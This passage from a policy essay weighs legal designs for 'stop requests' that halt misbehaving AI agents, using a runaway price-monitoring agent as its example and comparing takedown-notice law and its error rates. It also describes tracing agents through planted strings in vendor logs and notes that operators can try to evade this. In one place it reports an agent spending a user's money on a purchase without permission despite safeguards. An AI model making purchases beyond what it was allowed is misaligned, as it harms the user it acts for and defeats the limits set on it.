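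The DMCA also protects services against claims by the user whose material they removed. Giving agent vendors the same protection would encourage wrongful stops even more. A legislature could instead protect vendors from the affected party's claims but let a customer recover its losses from a careless halt. The vendor would then have some reason to check its own traffic records before closing the retailer's account.

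Immunity is a poor fit for operators. If the retailer could escape all liability for the damage by halting its agent on request, it would have less reason to check the settings beforehand. The bicycle-parts company would also have to bear the losses it suffered before it complained.

Lawmakers have considered safe harbors for AI companies, but with different conditions. Haykel describes two proposals. Under the May 2025 version of California's SB 813, developers could choose to have private organisations audit and certify how they handle serious risks. In return, they would gain a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Developers would have to publish details of their systems' training data, limitations and known failures,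 and the professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

The argument for such safe harbors is that they can prevent harm before anyone has to complain. A company that fears lawsuits has reason to keep its safety problems secret, but immunity can reward it for letting outsiders examine them. Audits and published documentation might also help the industry develop the standards that courts lack. With a safe harbor for stop requests, a vendor could know in advance what it has to do instead of guessing what a court might later consider reasonable.

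Haykel nevertheless sees serious problems with the two proposals. The private certifiers under SB 813 would need developers as customers and might compete by being lenient. An audit could become outdated within weeks as AI systems improve, and California's attorney general might lack the expertise to recognise this. Because both schemes are voluntary, the most careless companies could stay out.

His deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to make agents reliable enough to justify the immunity. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs despite safeguards designed to stop it from making purchases without permission. The objection matters less if the immunity depends on responding to stop requests, because a vendor can close an account even if it cannot make the agent reliable. But the concern about voluntary schemes applies just as much. An audit certificate would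 also be a poor substitute for a response, because a certified developer could ignore the bicycle-parts company and still use the certificate as a defence.

### A duty backed by fines

A legislature could also require operators, vendors and hosts to handle stop requests, and fine those that do not. The affected party would not have to prove in court who caused its losses, and *Cox* would not matter because the duty would come from a statute. The Congressional Research Service mentions a similar option for copyright, with Congress making the DMCA's requirements mandatory in some cases. The Take It Down Act of 2025 already requires the removal of intimate images posted without consent.

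The effect depends heavily on what the regulator can punish. Suppose a company paid a $20,000 fine, and no compensation, whenever it failed to halt an agent after a justified request. In the earlier example, the vendor would do best to halt the agent if the complaint had more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being true. The retailer would also over-comply, even though it bears the $1,000 cost of a halt itself, because halting would make financial sense for it once that chance passed 5%. A large fine that applies only to missed stops pushes everyone towards halting agents, especially the vendor and host.

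Under the DSA, national regulators can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching its duties, which include deciding on notices diligently and objectively. This approach is more balanced because a service that removes everything without looking also breaches those duties. A similar law for agents would fine a vendor for leaving stop requests unread or having nobody who could assess them, but not for every honest mistake. The vendor might still stop agents too readily if regulators mainly investigated complaints from affected parties and gave less attention to operators whose agents it had wrongly stopped.

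Fines also have disadvantages for the bicycle-parts company. The money goes to the state, and a regulator is unlikely to investigate a single incident at a small business unless others have complained about the same vendor. A duty to review requests therefore suits vendors and hosts, which would receive many requests, better than a retailer that might receive one in ten years.

### Ignored requests as evidence of negligence

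Under the last design, a court could treat a recipient's failure to act on a valid stop request as evidence of negligence. Haykel proposes a similar rule for developers. If a claimant shows that an agent caused an injury by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume that the developer is liable. The developer could rebut this by proving that it met the applicable standards or, where none exist, maintained reasonable safeguards. Haykel does not discuss stop requests, but an ignored request could trigger the same presumption. A softer rule would let the court weigh the ignored request alongside other evidence.

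In the earlier example, the retailer would have to pay $4,000 if it ignored a true complaint and lost in court. If it thinks the bicycle-parts company has only a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects to pay $800. That is less than the $1,000 cost of halting the agent, so the retailer would save money by leaving the agent running even if it knew the complaint was true. If the presumption raised the bicycle-parts company's chance of winning to four in five, the expected payment would be $3,200, and the retailer would do best to halt the agent when the complaint was more than about 31% likely to be true. That is fairly close to the 25% at which a halt makes sense for both companies together.

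Vendors and hosts would still tend to over-comply if the rule applied to them. They could defend a refusal by showing that they had checked the complaint and found good reason to doubt it. But if a check takes $50 of an employee's time and halting the agent costs the vendor $10, the vendor has little reason to check. The rule also might not apply to them, because US negligence law generally does not require a company to protect strangers from its customers. A legislature that wanted to make vendors accountable to affected parties would first have to create that duty.

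The presumption would also need a rule for requests that go unanswered. If the retailer's owner is asleep when the request arrives, he isn't ignoring it in the ordinary sense. A court could instead ask whether it was reasonable to let an agent work all night with no one available to receive a complaint and stop it. Operators would then have a reason to arrange in advance for a night contact or for the program to pause the agent automatically.

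## What a stop request must contain

A court could hardly blame a company for ignoring a stop request that was too vague to act on. Both takedown laws address vague complaints by listing what a notice should contain. Most of that list also works for requests to stop an agent, except for the location of the material.

### The parts of a takedown notice

Section 512(c)(3) of the DMCA (reproduced in full in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*) lists six parts of a notice, and Article 16(2) of the DSA (in the text from the Council of the EU) lists four. The parts serve the same purposes in both laws.

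| Purpose | DMCA notice | DSA notice |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the material | Identification of the material, with enough information for the service to find it | The exact electronic location, such as a web address, and any further details the service needs to identify the content |
| Stating the ground | Identification of the copyrighted work, and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised | A sufficiently substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal |
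| Identifying the sender | Contact details, such as an address, telephone number and email address | Name and email address, except in reports of certain sexual offences against children |
| Making the sender answerable | A signature, a statement that the notice is accurate, and a statement under penalty of perjury that the sender may act for the copyright owner | A statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete |

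The sender of a DMCA notice can state the ground briefly because it can only be copyright infringement, but the sender of a DSA notice has to explain what is illegal and why. A stop request needs a similar explanation because an agent can do harm in many ways.

The DMCA's threat of perjury covers only the sender's claim to represent the copyright owner. The law has a separate penalty for false accusations of infringement. The bicycle-parts company would be complaining on its own behalf, so the model vendor would rarely doubt its authority and would worry more about whether the flood of requests was real.

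The DMCA also has a sensible rule for incomplete notices. A notice only has to comply "substantially" with the list, and one that doesn't is not counted as evidence that the service knew about the infringement. But if the notice identifies the work and the material and gives the sender's contact details, the service can disregard it only after promptly trying to contact the sender or taking other reasonable steps to help complete it. Under a similar rule for agents, a vendor that received a clear but unsigned request at two in the morning would have to call the sender back.

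The DSA requires the host to provide a form that helps people include all four parts. The host must also confirm receipt without undue delay if the notice contains an electronic address. A confirmation would be especially useful to the bicycle-parts company, which could try someone else if none arrived within a few minutes.

### Where the list fails for agents

The Copyright Alliance (2020), which represents copyright owners, argued in testimony that mobile apps may have no readily accessible web address to cite in a notice. It also objected that courts expect owners to list the address of every infringing copy. The group has an interest in lighter requirements, but its example shows that a law built around web addresses can be hard to apply even to content that stays in one place.

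An agent has no fixed location, and the network addresses it uses don't reliably show who runs it. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop summary from the Institute for Security and Technology, traces part of the problem to existing login and record-keeping systems, which were built on the assumption that an identifiable person is behind each online action. The participants disagreed about how quickly agents are developing, but agreed that people still have little ability to tell who is acting online and on whose behalf.

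The affected party may also not know where to send the request. Under the DMCA, a service must publish the name, address, telephone number and email address of the person who receives its notices, and the Copyright Office keeps a public directory of these contacts. This works because the copyright owner knows which website shows the picture. A directory of model vendors and hosts would be easy to compile, but the bicycle-parts company would not know which of them to contact.

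An investigator may be able to trace an agent that holds conversations by identifying its model. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) studies how to do this for an anonymous chatbot without seeing its internal workings or hidden instructions. That could lead from a scam to the company that provides the model. The method would be little help with the price agent, which does not chat with anyone. Even where it worked, it would identify a model that many customers share, not the customer responsible.

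Once the affected party has found the vendor, it can ask for a halt without knowing the operator's name. It needs the name only if it later wants compensation. US copyright law has a quick procedure for getting a name. The copyright owner gives a federal court clerk a copy of the takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration that it wants the name only to protect its rights. If the papers are in order, the clerk issues the subpoena and the service must reveal what it knows about the user's identity. The bicycle-parts company has no copyright claim, so it would probably need an ordinary lawsuit to get the retailer's name.

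A photograph infringes copyright as soon as someone posts it without permission, and one look at the page may be enough to confirm that it is there. Each of the price agent's requests, however, looks ordinary, so the bicycle-parts company has to describe a pattern over time and compare it with normal use.

### What can replace a web address

The best substitute depends on what the recipient can look up. The host can match the network addresses in the bicycle-parts company's traffic records to a customer. The retailer can search its own logs for the name of the affected server. The vendor mainly sees its model's input and output. It may recognise a network address if the agent's program calls the model from the same server, but otherwise it needs some of the text that the agent read or wrote.

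All three need exact times, including the time zone. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store an agent's inputs and outputs with timestamps, location data and anonymised identifiers for each user and session. If the request gives times to the second, the recipient can search a few minutes of these logs instead of a whole night. A ChatGPT user reporting a problem can give OpenAI the conversation's identification number, which leads directly to the right log, but an outsider rarely has that number.

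An account name can be nearly as good. If the bicycle-parts company had required every program to register before requesting prices, it might find the retailer's name in its records. It could then contact the retailer directly, although a registration under a false name would be of little help.

The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues propose would serve a similar purpose for agents that never registered. The bicycle-parts company could copy an agent's ID into its request without knowing who runs the agent, and the vendor or a registry could look it up. But Chan and colleagues note that people can strip identity information from the data that carries it. Someone could also use another agent's ID unless the system verified it, so the recipient should check an ID against times and traffic before acting on it.

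The request also has to show that the harm is continuing. There is little need for this in a takedown notice, because the service can see whether the file is still online, but an agent may have finished its task before anyone reads the complaint. The bicycle-parts company should state when it last saw the agent's traffic, how fast the agent was sending requests and what its customers still cannot do. It should also give a telephone number that someone will answer during the night, so the recipient can ask whether a pause has worked.

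### Tracing an agent through its vendor

Even with good traffic records, the vendor may be unable to find the right account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect what an affected party sees with what a vendor records. One of its examples is a misconfigured price monitor, much like the retailer's agent, that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's interface.

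Only an authorised party can start the tracing process. This could be a law-enforcement agency, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider acting for the people affected. The restriction keeps the number of searches manageable and makes them harder for strangers to misuse. The process has four steps when the operator is not trying to hide.

1. The authorised party works out what the agent will read next. The price agent keeps returning to the same interface, so this is easy. If an agent moves from one target to another, the authorised party has to predict its next stop from earlier reports.
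2. It places a distinctive string of characters in that content and records when the agent collects it. The bicycle-parts company's server could, for instance, add an unusual reference code to its next reply.
3. It sends the string and a narrow time window to the vendor. If it doesn't know which vendor to ask, it can ask each one that takes part in the scheme.
4. The vendor searches its logs from that window for the string. A match leads to a session and the account that paid for it. After reviewing the match, the vendor can warn the customer, slow down or halt the agent, or disclose the account holder's identity if the law requires it.

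The server should send the code only to the addresses that are flooding it. If it added the same code to every reply, any other customer's agent that checked a price in the same minute would also match.

The method works only if the reference code reaches the model. The retailer's program might extract the price from each reply itself and pass only the price to the model, in which case the reference code would never enter the vendor's logs. Putting the reference code in a product's name might work better, but the altered name could end up in the retailer's catalogue.

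### How well tracing works

Chocron and colleagues tested their method on artificial conversations, on web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, and on an agent that tried to solve fifteen security puzzles on isolated servers. In the conversations and puzzles, an exact search recovered every planted string. This is a modest result, because a text search will find any string that is in the log.

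Getting the string to the model is harder, since many programs strip down a web page before a model reads it. The paper shows only the eight best of thirty results from the web tests. In those, ordinary clean-up software kept nearly all the strings, and when a language model extracted the content first, the strings still got through more than 60% of the time. A badly placed string may do much worse. If the first attempt failed, the bicycle-parts company would probably do better to try a different part of the reply, because the retailer's program is likely to treat the same field the same way each time.

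If an operator might remove an obvious code, the authorised party can instead plant features of meaning or style, such as a conversation's topic and tone or a web page's subject and layout. The vendor then uses a classifier, a program that estimates which features are present, and counts a session as a match if it finds enough of them. The table gives the results for five planted features when nobody is trying to avoid detection.

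| Setting | Features required for a match | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Security puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

These false matches could make the results hard to use. If a vendor had 10,000 unrelated sessions in the time window and they behaved like the test web pages, the search would wrongly match about 1,060 of them. Requiring all five features would lower the false-match rate to 2.0%, or about 200 sessions, but the search would then find only 86.3% of the marked pages. A vendor that halted every matching account would make hundreds of wrongful stops to catch one agent. Chocron and colleagues therefore want the vendor to rank the matches and have its abuse team review them, rather than halt agents automatically.

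The false-match rate for the puzzles is also uncertain because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, compared with 180,000 conversations and about 200,000 web pages. In the web and puzzle tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier for the classifier to detect. Chocron and colleagues also tested operators who try to avoid tracing. Evasion made detection less reliable, much more so in some settings than in others, and often interfered with the agent's own work.

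None of this matters much for the price agent, because the retailer has no reason to hide and a long random code is very unlikely to appear in another customer's session by chance.

A search takes longer the more sessions the vendor has to examine. In tests with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, the time rose in proportion to the number. Searching tokens, the numerical units in which models process text, was about twice as fast as searching characters. A vendor can also divide its logs among many machines and search them at the same time. Chocron and colleagues conclude that the method is practical for large vendors, but they refer to millions of concurrent sessions, far more than they tested. It is therefore important to keep the time window narrow and to limit who can request a search.

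### Agents that tracing cannot reach

The method does not work when an operator runs the model on its own hardware, because no vendor has a log to search. If the retailer did this, the bicycle-parts company would have to find the retailer through network addresses or an account name. The method can still work for openly available models, because many operators use them through a hosting company, which can keep and search logs like any other vendor.

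Some vendors will have no logs either. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, which is long enough for a request sent the same night. But Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. If the retailer had such an agreement, the vendor might have no record that the string reached the model.

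The account may also belong to someone other than the operator. If the retailer bought its agent from a software company that served hundreds of shops through one vendor account, the search would lead to the software company. The vendor should then forward the request to that company, because closing the account would halt every shop's agent. The software company would need its own logs to tell the shops apart.

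Investigators can trace agents without planted strings by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual cases, but they object that each case needs its own investigation across several companies, and that such investigations will not keep up as agents cause more incidents. For the bicycle-parts company, even one would take far too long.

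### A complete request and a defective one

Suppose the bicycle-parts company has reached an authorised party that can plant a string and contact vendors. The company doesn't know who operates the agent. At 02:24, the authorised party could send the following request to every vendor in the scheme, with a copy to the host of the network addresses. All the details are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
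| Sender | Helen Marsh, owner of the bicycle-parts company. Mobile 555-0142, answered all night. The authorised party has confirmed her identity by calling the company's published number. |
| Activity | Automated price requests to our public interface on 6 October 2026. From 02:00 to 02:20 (UTC−4), we received 48,000 requests for the same 53 prices, about 900 for each price. A normal user asks for each price once a night. |
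| Network addresses | 203.0.113.24 and 203.0.113.25. Traffic records attached. |
| Account or agent ID | None. Our interface does not require registration, and the requests carry no ID. |
| Tracing string | Reference code 9K4T-27QX-M6RD, sent only to these two addresses. They collected it at 02:21:12. Please search from 02:21:00 to 02:23:00. |
| Harm | Our server is overloaded. Customers have been unable to place orders since 01:50. |
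| Is it continuing? | Yes. At 02:23, we were still receiving 40 requests a second. |
| What we have tried | We blocked both addresses at 02:05. This also cut off two repair shops that order from us through the same addresses, so we removed the block at 02:11. |
| Action requested | Stop this agent's requests to our server and keep its logs. We are not asking you to close the customer's account. |
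| Statement | I believe in good faith that this information is accurate and complete, and I am authorised to act for the company. |

The host can use the addresses, a vendor can use the string, and either can call Marsh to check whether the flood is continuing. The entry about the failed block shows that the company has already tried to solve the problem itself. The requested action is narrow, which matters if the vendor's customer runs other agents from the same account. Neither takedown law requires senders to say what they have already tried or how limited an action would be enough, but both details would help someone who has to decide quickly.

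A different sender might write to a vendor from an email address that gives no name:

> Your AI has been attacking our website all week and has cost us thousands. We know which retailer is behind it. Close their account immediately or we will sue.

The vendor should return this request, because it contains nothing that the vendor could search for or check. It gives no times, traffic records or text that the agent read, and "all week" does not show that the agent is still active. The sender does not explain how it identified the retailer, and asks for a far broader stop than the complaint could justify. A useful reply would name the missing information:

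> We cannot find the activity you describe. Please tell us who you are, give us a telephone number, and send the exact times and time zone, the network addresses and a sample of the requests. Is the activity still going on?

The vendor should send this reply within minutes, since a badly written complaint may still be true. A company that really is being flooded with traffic can copy most of the missing details from its server logs.

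However, complete paperwork does not prove the complaint. A dishonest rival could even get a real tracing string into the retailer's account, because the price agent visits competitors' servers. Finding the string there would show that the agent had read something from the rival's server, but not that it had sent more than one request.

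## How often takedown notices are wrong

Services that handle copyright complaints have received false and mistaken ones for more than two decades, and researchers have tried to count them. The harm depends on the share of notices that are bad, the share of bad notices that services obey, and the damage each wrongful removal does. Press accounts often repeat two findings, that 28% of takedown requests are questionable and that Google acts on 97.5% of all requests. Together, these figures suggest that notice systems remove a lot of lawful material, but the second isn't specific to bad requests, and neither measures the damage from wrongful removals.

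A vendor can receive more bad stop requests than another yet make fewer wrongful stops. Suppose two model vendors each receive 1,000 stop requests. The first receives 30 bad ones and obeys 28 of them, while the second receives 300 bad ones and obeys 15.

### Requests from automated senders

The 28% figure comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016, updated 2017), which combines interviews with two counts of defective requests. For the larger count, the researchers obtained notices from May to October 2013 from Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send the complaints they receive. The notices contained more than 108 million requests, each asking for the removal of one item. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand.

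Almost all the requests in the archive were for Google to remove a link from its web search results. All the requests in the sample appeared to be automated. Copyright owners or their contractors use software that searches the web for titles and artists' names and generates a request for each apparent match.

In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material was clearly not the work the sender had named. A contractor protecting the television series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*, and a music trade association looking for songs by Usher found a film called *The House of Usher*. Including these mismatches, 28.4% of the requests were questionable in at least one way. In 10.6%, the material was hard to find, usually because the address led to a page that listed many works. Another common doubt was whether fair use applied. This US rule allows some copying without permission, for example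 for criticism or teaching.

When in doubt, the researchers generally treated requests as valid. In 26% of cases, they could not examine the material because it was no longer online, so they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld some requests it had refused, including duplicates. Both choices probably make the count of bad requests too low.

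Some software kept searching for sites that no longer existed. The file-sharing site Megaupload closed in January 2012, but several senders were still asking Google to remove links to it well into 2014. Such requests remove nothing of value, but they take up a service's time. A request to stop an AI agent that has already finished its task would take up a vendor's time in the same way.

*Copyrighting Copywrongs* (Seng 2021) used a computer to check about three million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015. This method covered far more notices but found mainly errors that a program can recognise. A notice can contain several complaints, each about a different work. In 9.8% of notices, at least one complaint gave no web address for the infringing material, and in 5.5% at least one did not describe the copyrighted work. Almost all notices included a signature and a sworn statement.

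A complaint without an address cannot cause a wrongful removal, because it gives Google nothing to remove. Seng suggests that some senders' software deleted doubtful addresses and then submitted the complaints without them. The senders could have avoided this, since a smaller sender with 3.4 million complaints left the address out of only 0.56% of them, compared with 6% for the British music industry's trade association.

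The share of complaints that did not describe the work fell from 5.87% in 2013 to 0.006% in 2015, perhaps because Google tightened its submission rules. A vendor could similarly reject any stop request that lacks a time or a telephone number. But requiring more information on a form could not have prevented the contractor's mistake over *New Girl*, which was the wrong programme.

### Requests from people

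Urban and colleagues separately examined requests to Google's image search, where copyright owners usually wrote their own complaints. In a random sample of 1,732 of the roughly 33,000 requests from the same six months, 70.2% were questionable.

One woman, identified by the pseudonym Ella Miller, had sent more than half of the requests in the sample. She was in an online dispute over modelling photographs, and most of her requests targeted forum posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. She may have had good reason to object to the posts, but none of her requests concerned copyright. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to 36.8%.

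The table compares the two samples. Some requests had more than one defect, and a dash means that the researchers gave no separate figure.

| Reason for doubt | Automated requests, almost all to web search | Image search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| The material is clearly not the work named | 4.2% | – |
| The request may not meet the legal requirements, mostly because it does not properly identify the work or the material | 15.4% | 2.9% |
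| The use may be fair | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| The complaint is about something other than copyright, or copyright protection is weak | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| The sender may not own the copyright | – | 6.1% |
| The work is probably out of copyright | – | 1.0% |
| **At least one reason** | **28.4%** | **36.8%** |

Karaganis told TorrentFreak, for its article *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, that human senders "turn out to be even worse on average" than automated ones. The samples support this as a description of the requests each group sent, but they don't fairly compare the accuracy of people and software. More than two-thirds of the automated requests concerned torrent and file-search sites, where most of the material is likely to infringe. The image requests were much more likely to target social media, blogs and personal websites. People might be as accurate as the software when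 complaining about torrent sites, and the software might be far less accurate on blogs.

Software and people differ more clearly in the kinds of mistake they make. Software tends to confuse similar titles or point to the wrong page. People usually know which picture or post they want removed, but they often use copyright law for a complaint about privacy, reputation or a business rival. The bicycle-parts company is unlikely to be wrong that its server is overloaded, but it might blame the wrong agent or ask a vendor to do far more than it should.

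Other research suggests that people often misuse takedown notices. Urban and Quilter (2006) examined 876 notices in the same archive from 2002 to 2005, before automated sending became common. Nearly 10% failed to meet the legal requirements, and another 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim. According to a research review from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 55% of the notices in that study involved disputes between competitors. Agents that deal with other businesses could attract similar complaints from rivals.

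The review also describes a 2018 study by Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, who collected 9,890 requests to remove Israeli web pages from Google's search results. About 66% concerned damage to someone's reputation rather than copyright, and a single sender sent most of these. Of the copyright complaints, at least 88% identified clear infringements and 5% targeted uses that were probably lawful.

The copyright complaints Google received about Israeli sites were therefore mostly sound or mostly improper, depending on whether one person's requests are included. The same is true of the image search sample. An average error rate is of little use to a vendor if a few senders can change it so much. A separate record for each sender would be more useful, although it would not help the vendor judge someone who had never complained before.

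### Objections to the study

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, Madigan and Hartline (2016) accuse Urban and colleagues of presenting a policy argument as independent research. Madigan and Hartline want stronger protection for copyright owners and object to recommendations that would make it riskier to send a notice.

Their best objection is that the data come almost entirely from Google. Fewer than 0.008% of the requests in the archive went to anyone else, and the archive does not include YouTube, which Google owns. Removing a search result also leaves the page online. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot extend the results to all notices. The 28.4% figure is therefore weak evidence about a web host that receives 50 handwritten complaints a year, and even weaker evidence about a model vendor.

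Madigan and Hartline also point out that a "questionable" notice is not necessarily false. A remix may or may not be fair use, and a court might accept a notice that the researchers considered vague. Urban and colleagues say much the same, and present the 28.4% as the share of notices that would benefit from human review, not the share that are false.

Madigan and Hartline's criticism about vague addresses is less convincing. They argue that Google must have been able to find the material, since it complied with 97.5% of notices. But Google can remove a link to a page that lists 50 works without knowing which one the sender meant, and doing so also removes the other 49 from its search results.

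They also object that the researchers examined only 1,826 of 108 million requests, but the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not on its fraction of the total. Urban and colleagues give a margin of error of 2.29 percentage points, which is correct for a share near 50%. For the 4.2% of obvious mismatches, the standard formula gives a margin of only about 0.9 points, which implies between 3.5 and 5.5 million mismatched requests in six months. The image search sample is less reliable because seven senders produced 78% of it, so a different six months could have given a very different result.

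The later data show people making even more mistakes, but this is weak evidence for another criticism, that extra human review might achieve little. The people in the image search sample were complainants, many of whom had a personal interest in the outcome, not trained and neutral employees checking a request.

Google's funding is another reason for caution. The company gave money to the American Assembly, the Columbia University institute where Karaganis worked, while the Sloan Foundation supported the research at Berkeley. The researchers say that neither funder influenced the study or saw the results before publication. TorrentFreak notes that the findings match Google's position. A researcher sympathetic to Google might be too quick to see a possible fair use, but could hardly make a correct request appear to name the wrong television series. Google also withheld some of the requests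 it had refused, which made senders look better and was not in Google's interest.

The finding about obvious mismatches therefore holds up best against the criticism. About 4% of automated requests to Google's search engine obviously named the wrong thing, even though 95% of all the requests came from senders accepted into Google's programme for trusted complainants. The 28.4% estimate is a sound measure of how many requests deserved a closer look.

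### How often services obey bad notices

The 97.5% is Google's own figure for all the requests it received. Seng dates it to 2011 and 2012, before the requests that Urban and colleagues sampled, and reports that Google's rate was above 98% in 2015. TorrentFreak combines the 97.5% with the 28% to infer that Google obeyed the vast majority of questionable requests.

That inference is reasonable if the rate was similar in 2013. Questionable requests made up 28.4% of the total, so even if Google refused 2.5% of all requests and every one of those was questionable, it still obeyed about 91% of the questionable requests. The calculation is less conclusive for the obvious mismatches. If Google refused only those, it obeyed about 40% of them. The true share is probably higher, because Google probably refused other requests too.

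Some services' rates differ from Google's. Twitter complied with 61.8% of requests in the second half of 2013, and with 74% two years later. In 2014, Reddit refused 62% of the 176 requests it received, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia refused 76% of the 21 it received. Those two had few enough requests to look at each one, while Google processed 345 million that year.

Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 29 online services and six large senders of notices about these decisions. They began with the 100 most visited websites in the United States and asked participants to suggest others. The group was varied but not representative, and it did not include people whose material had been removed.

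Most of the services still had employees read the notices, and nine received fewer than 100 in 2013. Even so, most said they removed material when unsure, mainly because they feared large damages for infringement. Four complied with every request. One service that examined borderline cases carefully described each refusal as "betting the company". Another sometimes asked a sender to withdraw a weak notice, but removed the material if the sender insisted.

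Several services said the best predictor of a poor notice was a sender who had rarely or never complained before. Some checked those notices more closely, and one treated misspelled words as a warning sign. That may work well for copyright, but the owner of the bicycle-parts company would also be a first-time sender, writing in a hurry at two in the morning. A vendor that distrusted her request for those reasons could easily ignore a real emergency.

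Researchers have also tested services by complaining about material they knew to be lawful. In 2004, Nas, of the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted a famous nineteenth-century political essay whose copyright had expired. Nas then complained to each provider under a different identity, and seven of the ten removed the essay.

Ahlert and colleagues ran a similar experiment the same year with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859. A British provider removed it without question, while an American one first asked the complainant for the formal statements that the DMCA requires. This suggests that a small formal requirement might deter a dishonest sender, but the experiment compared only two companies.

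In a later test in India, Dara sent several services increasingly unreasonable requests. According to the review from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, some services removed material on clearly invalid grounds, and some also removed material that the request had not mentioned. A vendor might make the second mistake by closing the retailer's whole account when the bicycle-parts company complained about only one agent.

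These tests show what services did with particular bad complaints, which large collections of notices usually cannot. But they involved few companies, and two of them date from 2004. Nas's material was also of little commercial value to the providers, who might have defended an important customer more vigorously.

In a survey published by the French culture ministry in 2020, 13% of people who had shared other people's audio or video on a platform said they had had at least one upload blocked. Of those, 58% had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of the challenges had succeeded, so the platforms had reversed about a third of these most recent blocks. The survey relied on users' own reports and did not separate blocks that followed a complaint from those imposed by an automatic filter, so it does not give an error rate for notices.

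### Valid notices that services ignore

Nearly all this research looks for lawful material that services removed, rather than unlawful material they left online. The Stanford review says that many of the studies come from people with a particular interest in free expression. Its author, who used to work on removals at Google, would like more data from copyright owners and victims of defamation.

Google's compliance rate limits how often it could have made this second error. If it refused 2.5% of requests and all of them came from the 71.6% that raised no questions, it would have wrongly refused about 3.5% of those. That small share could still amount to millions of requests. We can infer less from the refusals by Reddit and Wikipedia's foundation, because the figures do not show how many of the refused notices were valid.

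Recipients can also ignore a complaint without refusing it. The large copyright owners whom Urban and colleagues interviewed were most frustrated by foreign piracy sites that did not respond to notices at all. Those sites do not publish compliance rates. Cox rarely closed an account for infringement, but whether it ignored valid notices depends on what response one thinks those notices deserved.

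Copyright owners' own mistakes can also hurt them. When a sender leaves the web address out of a notice, Google cannot remove the material even if it infringes. Seng describes this as a missed opportunity to enforce the copyright.

Nas's test could not detect whether providers ignored notices. All the material in the test complaints was lawful, so a provider that ignored every email would have passed.

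### The harm from a wrongful removal

The effects of wrongful removals are harder to measure than the number of removals. Sag (2017) writes in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* that neither the value of the lawful expression suppressed by misuse of the takedown system nor the harm from infringement is easy to measure.

The damage from a mistaken removal varies widely. Readers may still find a film review if Google wrongly removes one of several links to it. But if YouTube removes a political advertisement shortly before an election, as happened to John McCain's presidential campaign in October 2008, restoring it two weeks later may be of little use.

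Removals may also discourage people from publishing other things. One study followed nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts targeted by takedown requests and found that they posted 3.2% less afterwards. The researchers did not examine what people had stopped posting, so some of the missing posts may have been further infringements.

### What would be different for agents

These studies help identify what might raise or lower the error rate for requests to stop an AI agent. Their percentages would be a poor estimate of that rate, since none of the studies measured such requests.

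Stop requests would probably identify the wrong target more often than takedown notices do. Even senders who could copy a web address often failed to point to the right material, and the bicycle-parts company has only network addresses. Stop requests would also more often be out of date by the time someone read them. But the company has measured a real problem on its own server, whereas copyright software only searches for matching words. Complaints from people who have suffered an obvious loss might be right about the harm more often than about its source.

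The share of bad requests could rise quickly if agents began sending stop requests. Google received 4,275 notices in 2009 and 441,370 in 2012, as copyright owners automated their searches. A vendor that could read each of its first 100 stop requests would need a different method if software began sending thousands a day. The mistakes might then look more like those in the large sample, with complete, correctly signed requests that named the wrong agent.

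A bad stop request is also harder to define than a bad takedown notice. Urban and colleagues could compare each notice with copyright law, but there is no law yet on when an agent's behaviour justifies a stop. If the price agent slowed the small company's server by 10%, reviewers might disagree about whether a stop request was valid. Researchers would have to settle on a standard to measure errors, and vendors would need one to avoid them.

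Vendors might obey fewer bad requests than copyright hosts do, because after *Cox* a US vendor may risk little by ignoring a complaint. They would then ignore more valid requests too. A law that punished vendors only for failing to stop agents they should have stopped would lead them to obey more requests, both valid and bad, and very short deadlines could do the same. How often vendors obey is therefore partly up to lawmakers.

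The harm from wrongly stopping an agent should often be easier to express in money than the harm from wrongly removing a blog post. The retailer can work out what a night without current prices cost it. But the amount would depend heavily on the agent's task and on how much else the vendor shut down. Missing one price check might cost almost nothing, while closing an account that also runs customer service could cost thousands of dollars. A vendor therefore couldn't tell how much damage it had done from its number of wrongful stops alone.

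Researchers could measure both kinds of error with an updated version of Nas's test. They could rent two servers, run one agent that floods the first and another that queries the second at a normal rate, and send the model vendor a similar stop request about each. Repeating this with several vendors would show how often they stop the harmless agent and how often they leave the harmful one running. The researchers would control the agents and the servers, so a wrong decision would hurt nobody else.

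## What very short deadlines have done

While someone spends an hour checking a stop request, the price agent sends the bicycle-parts company another 144,000 requests. A legislature might set a deadline to prevent such delays. Four laws on online content have set deadlines, ranging from 30 minutes to 48 hours.

| Law | Who can start the clock | What must happen in time | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
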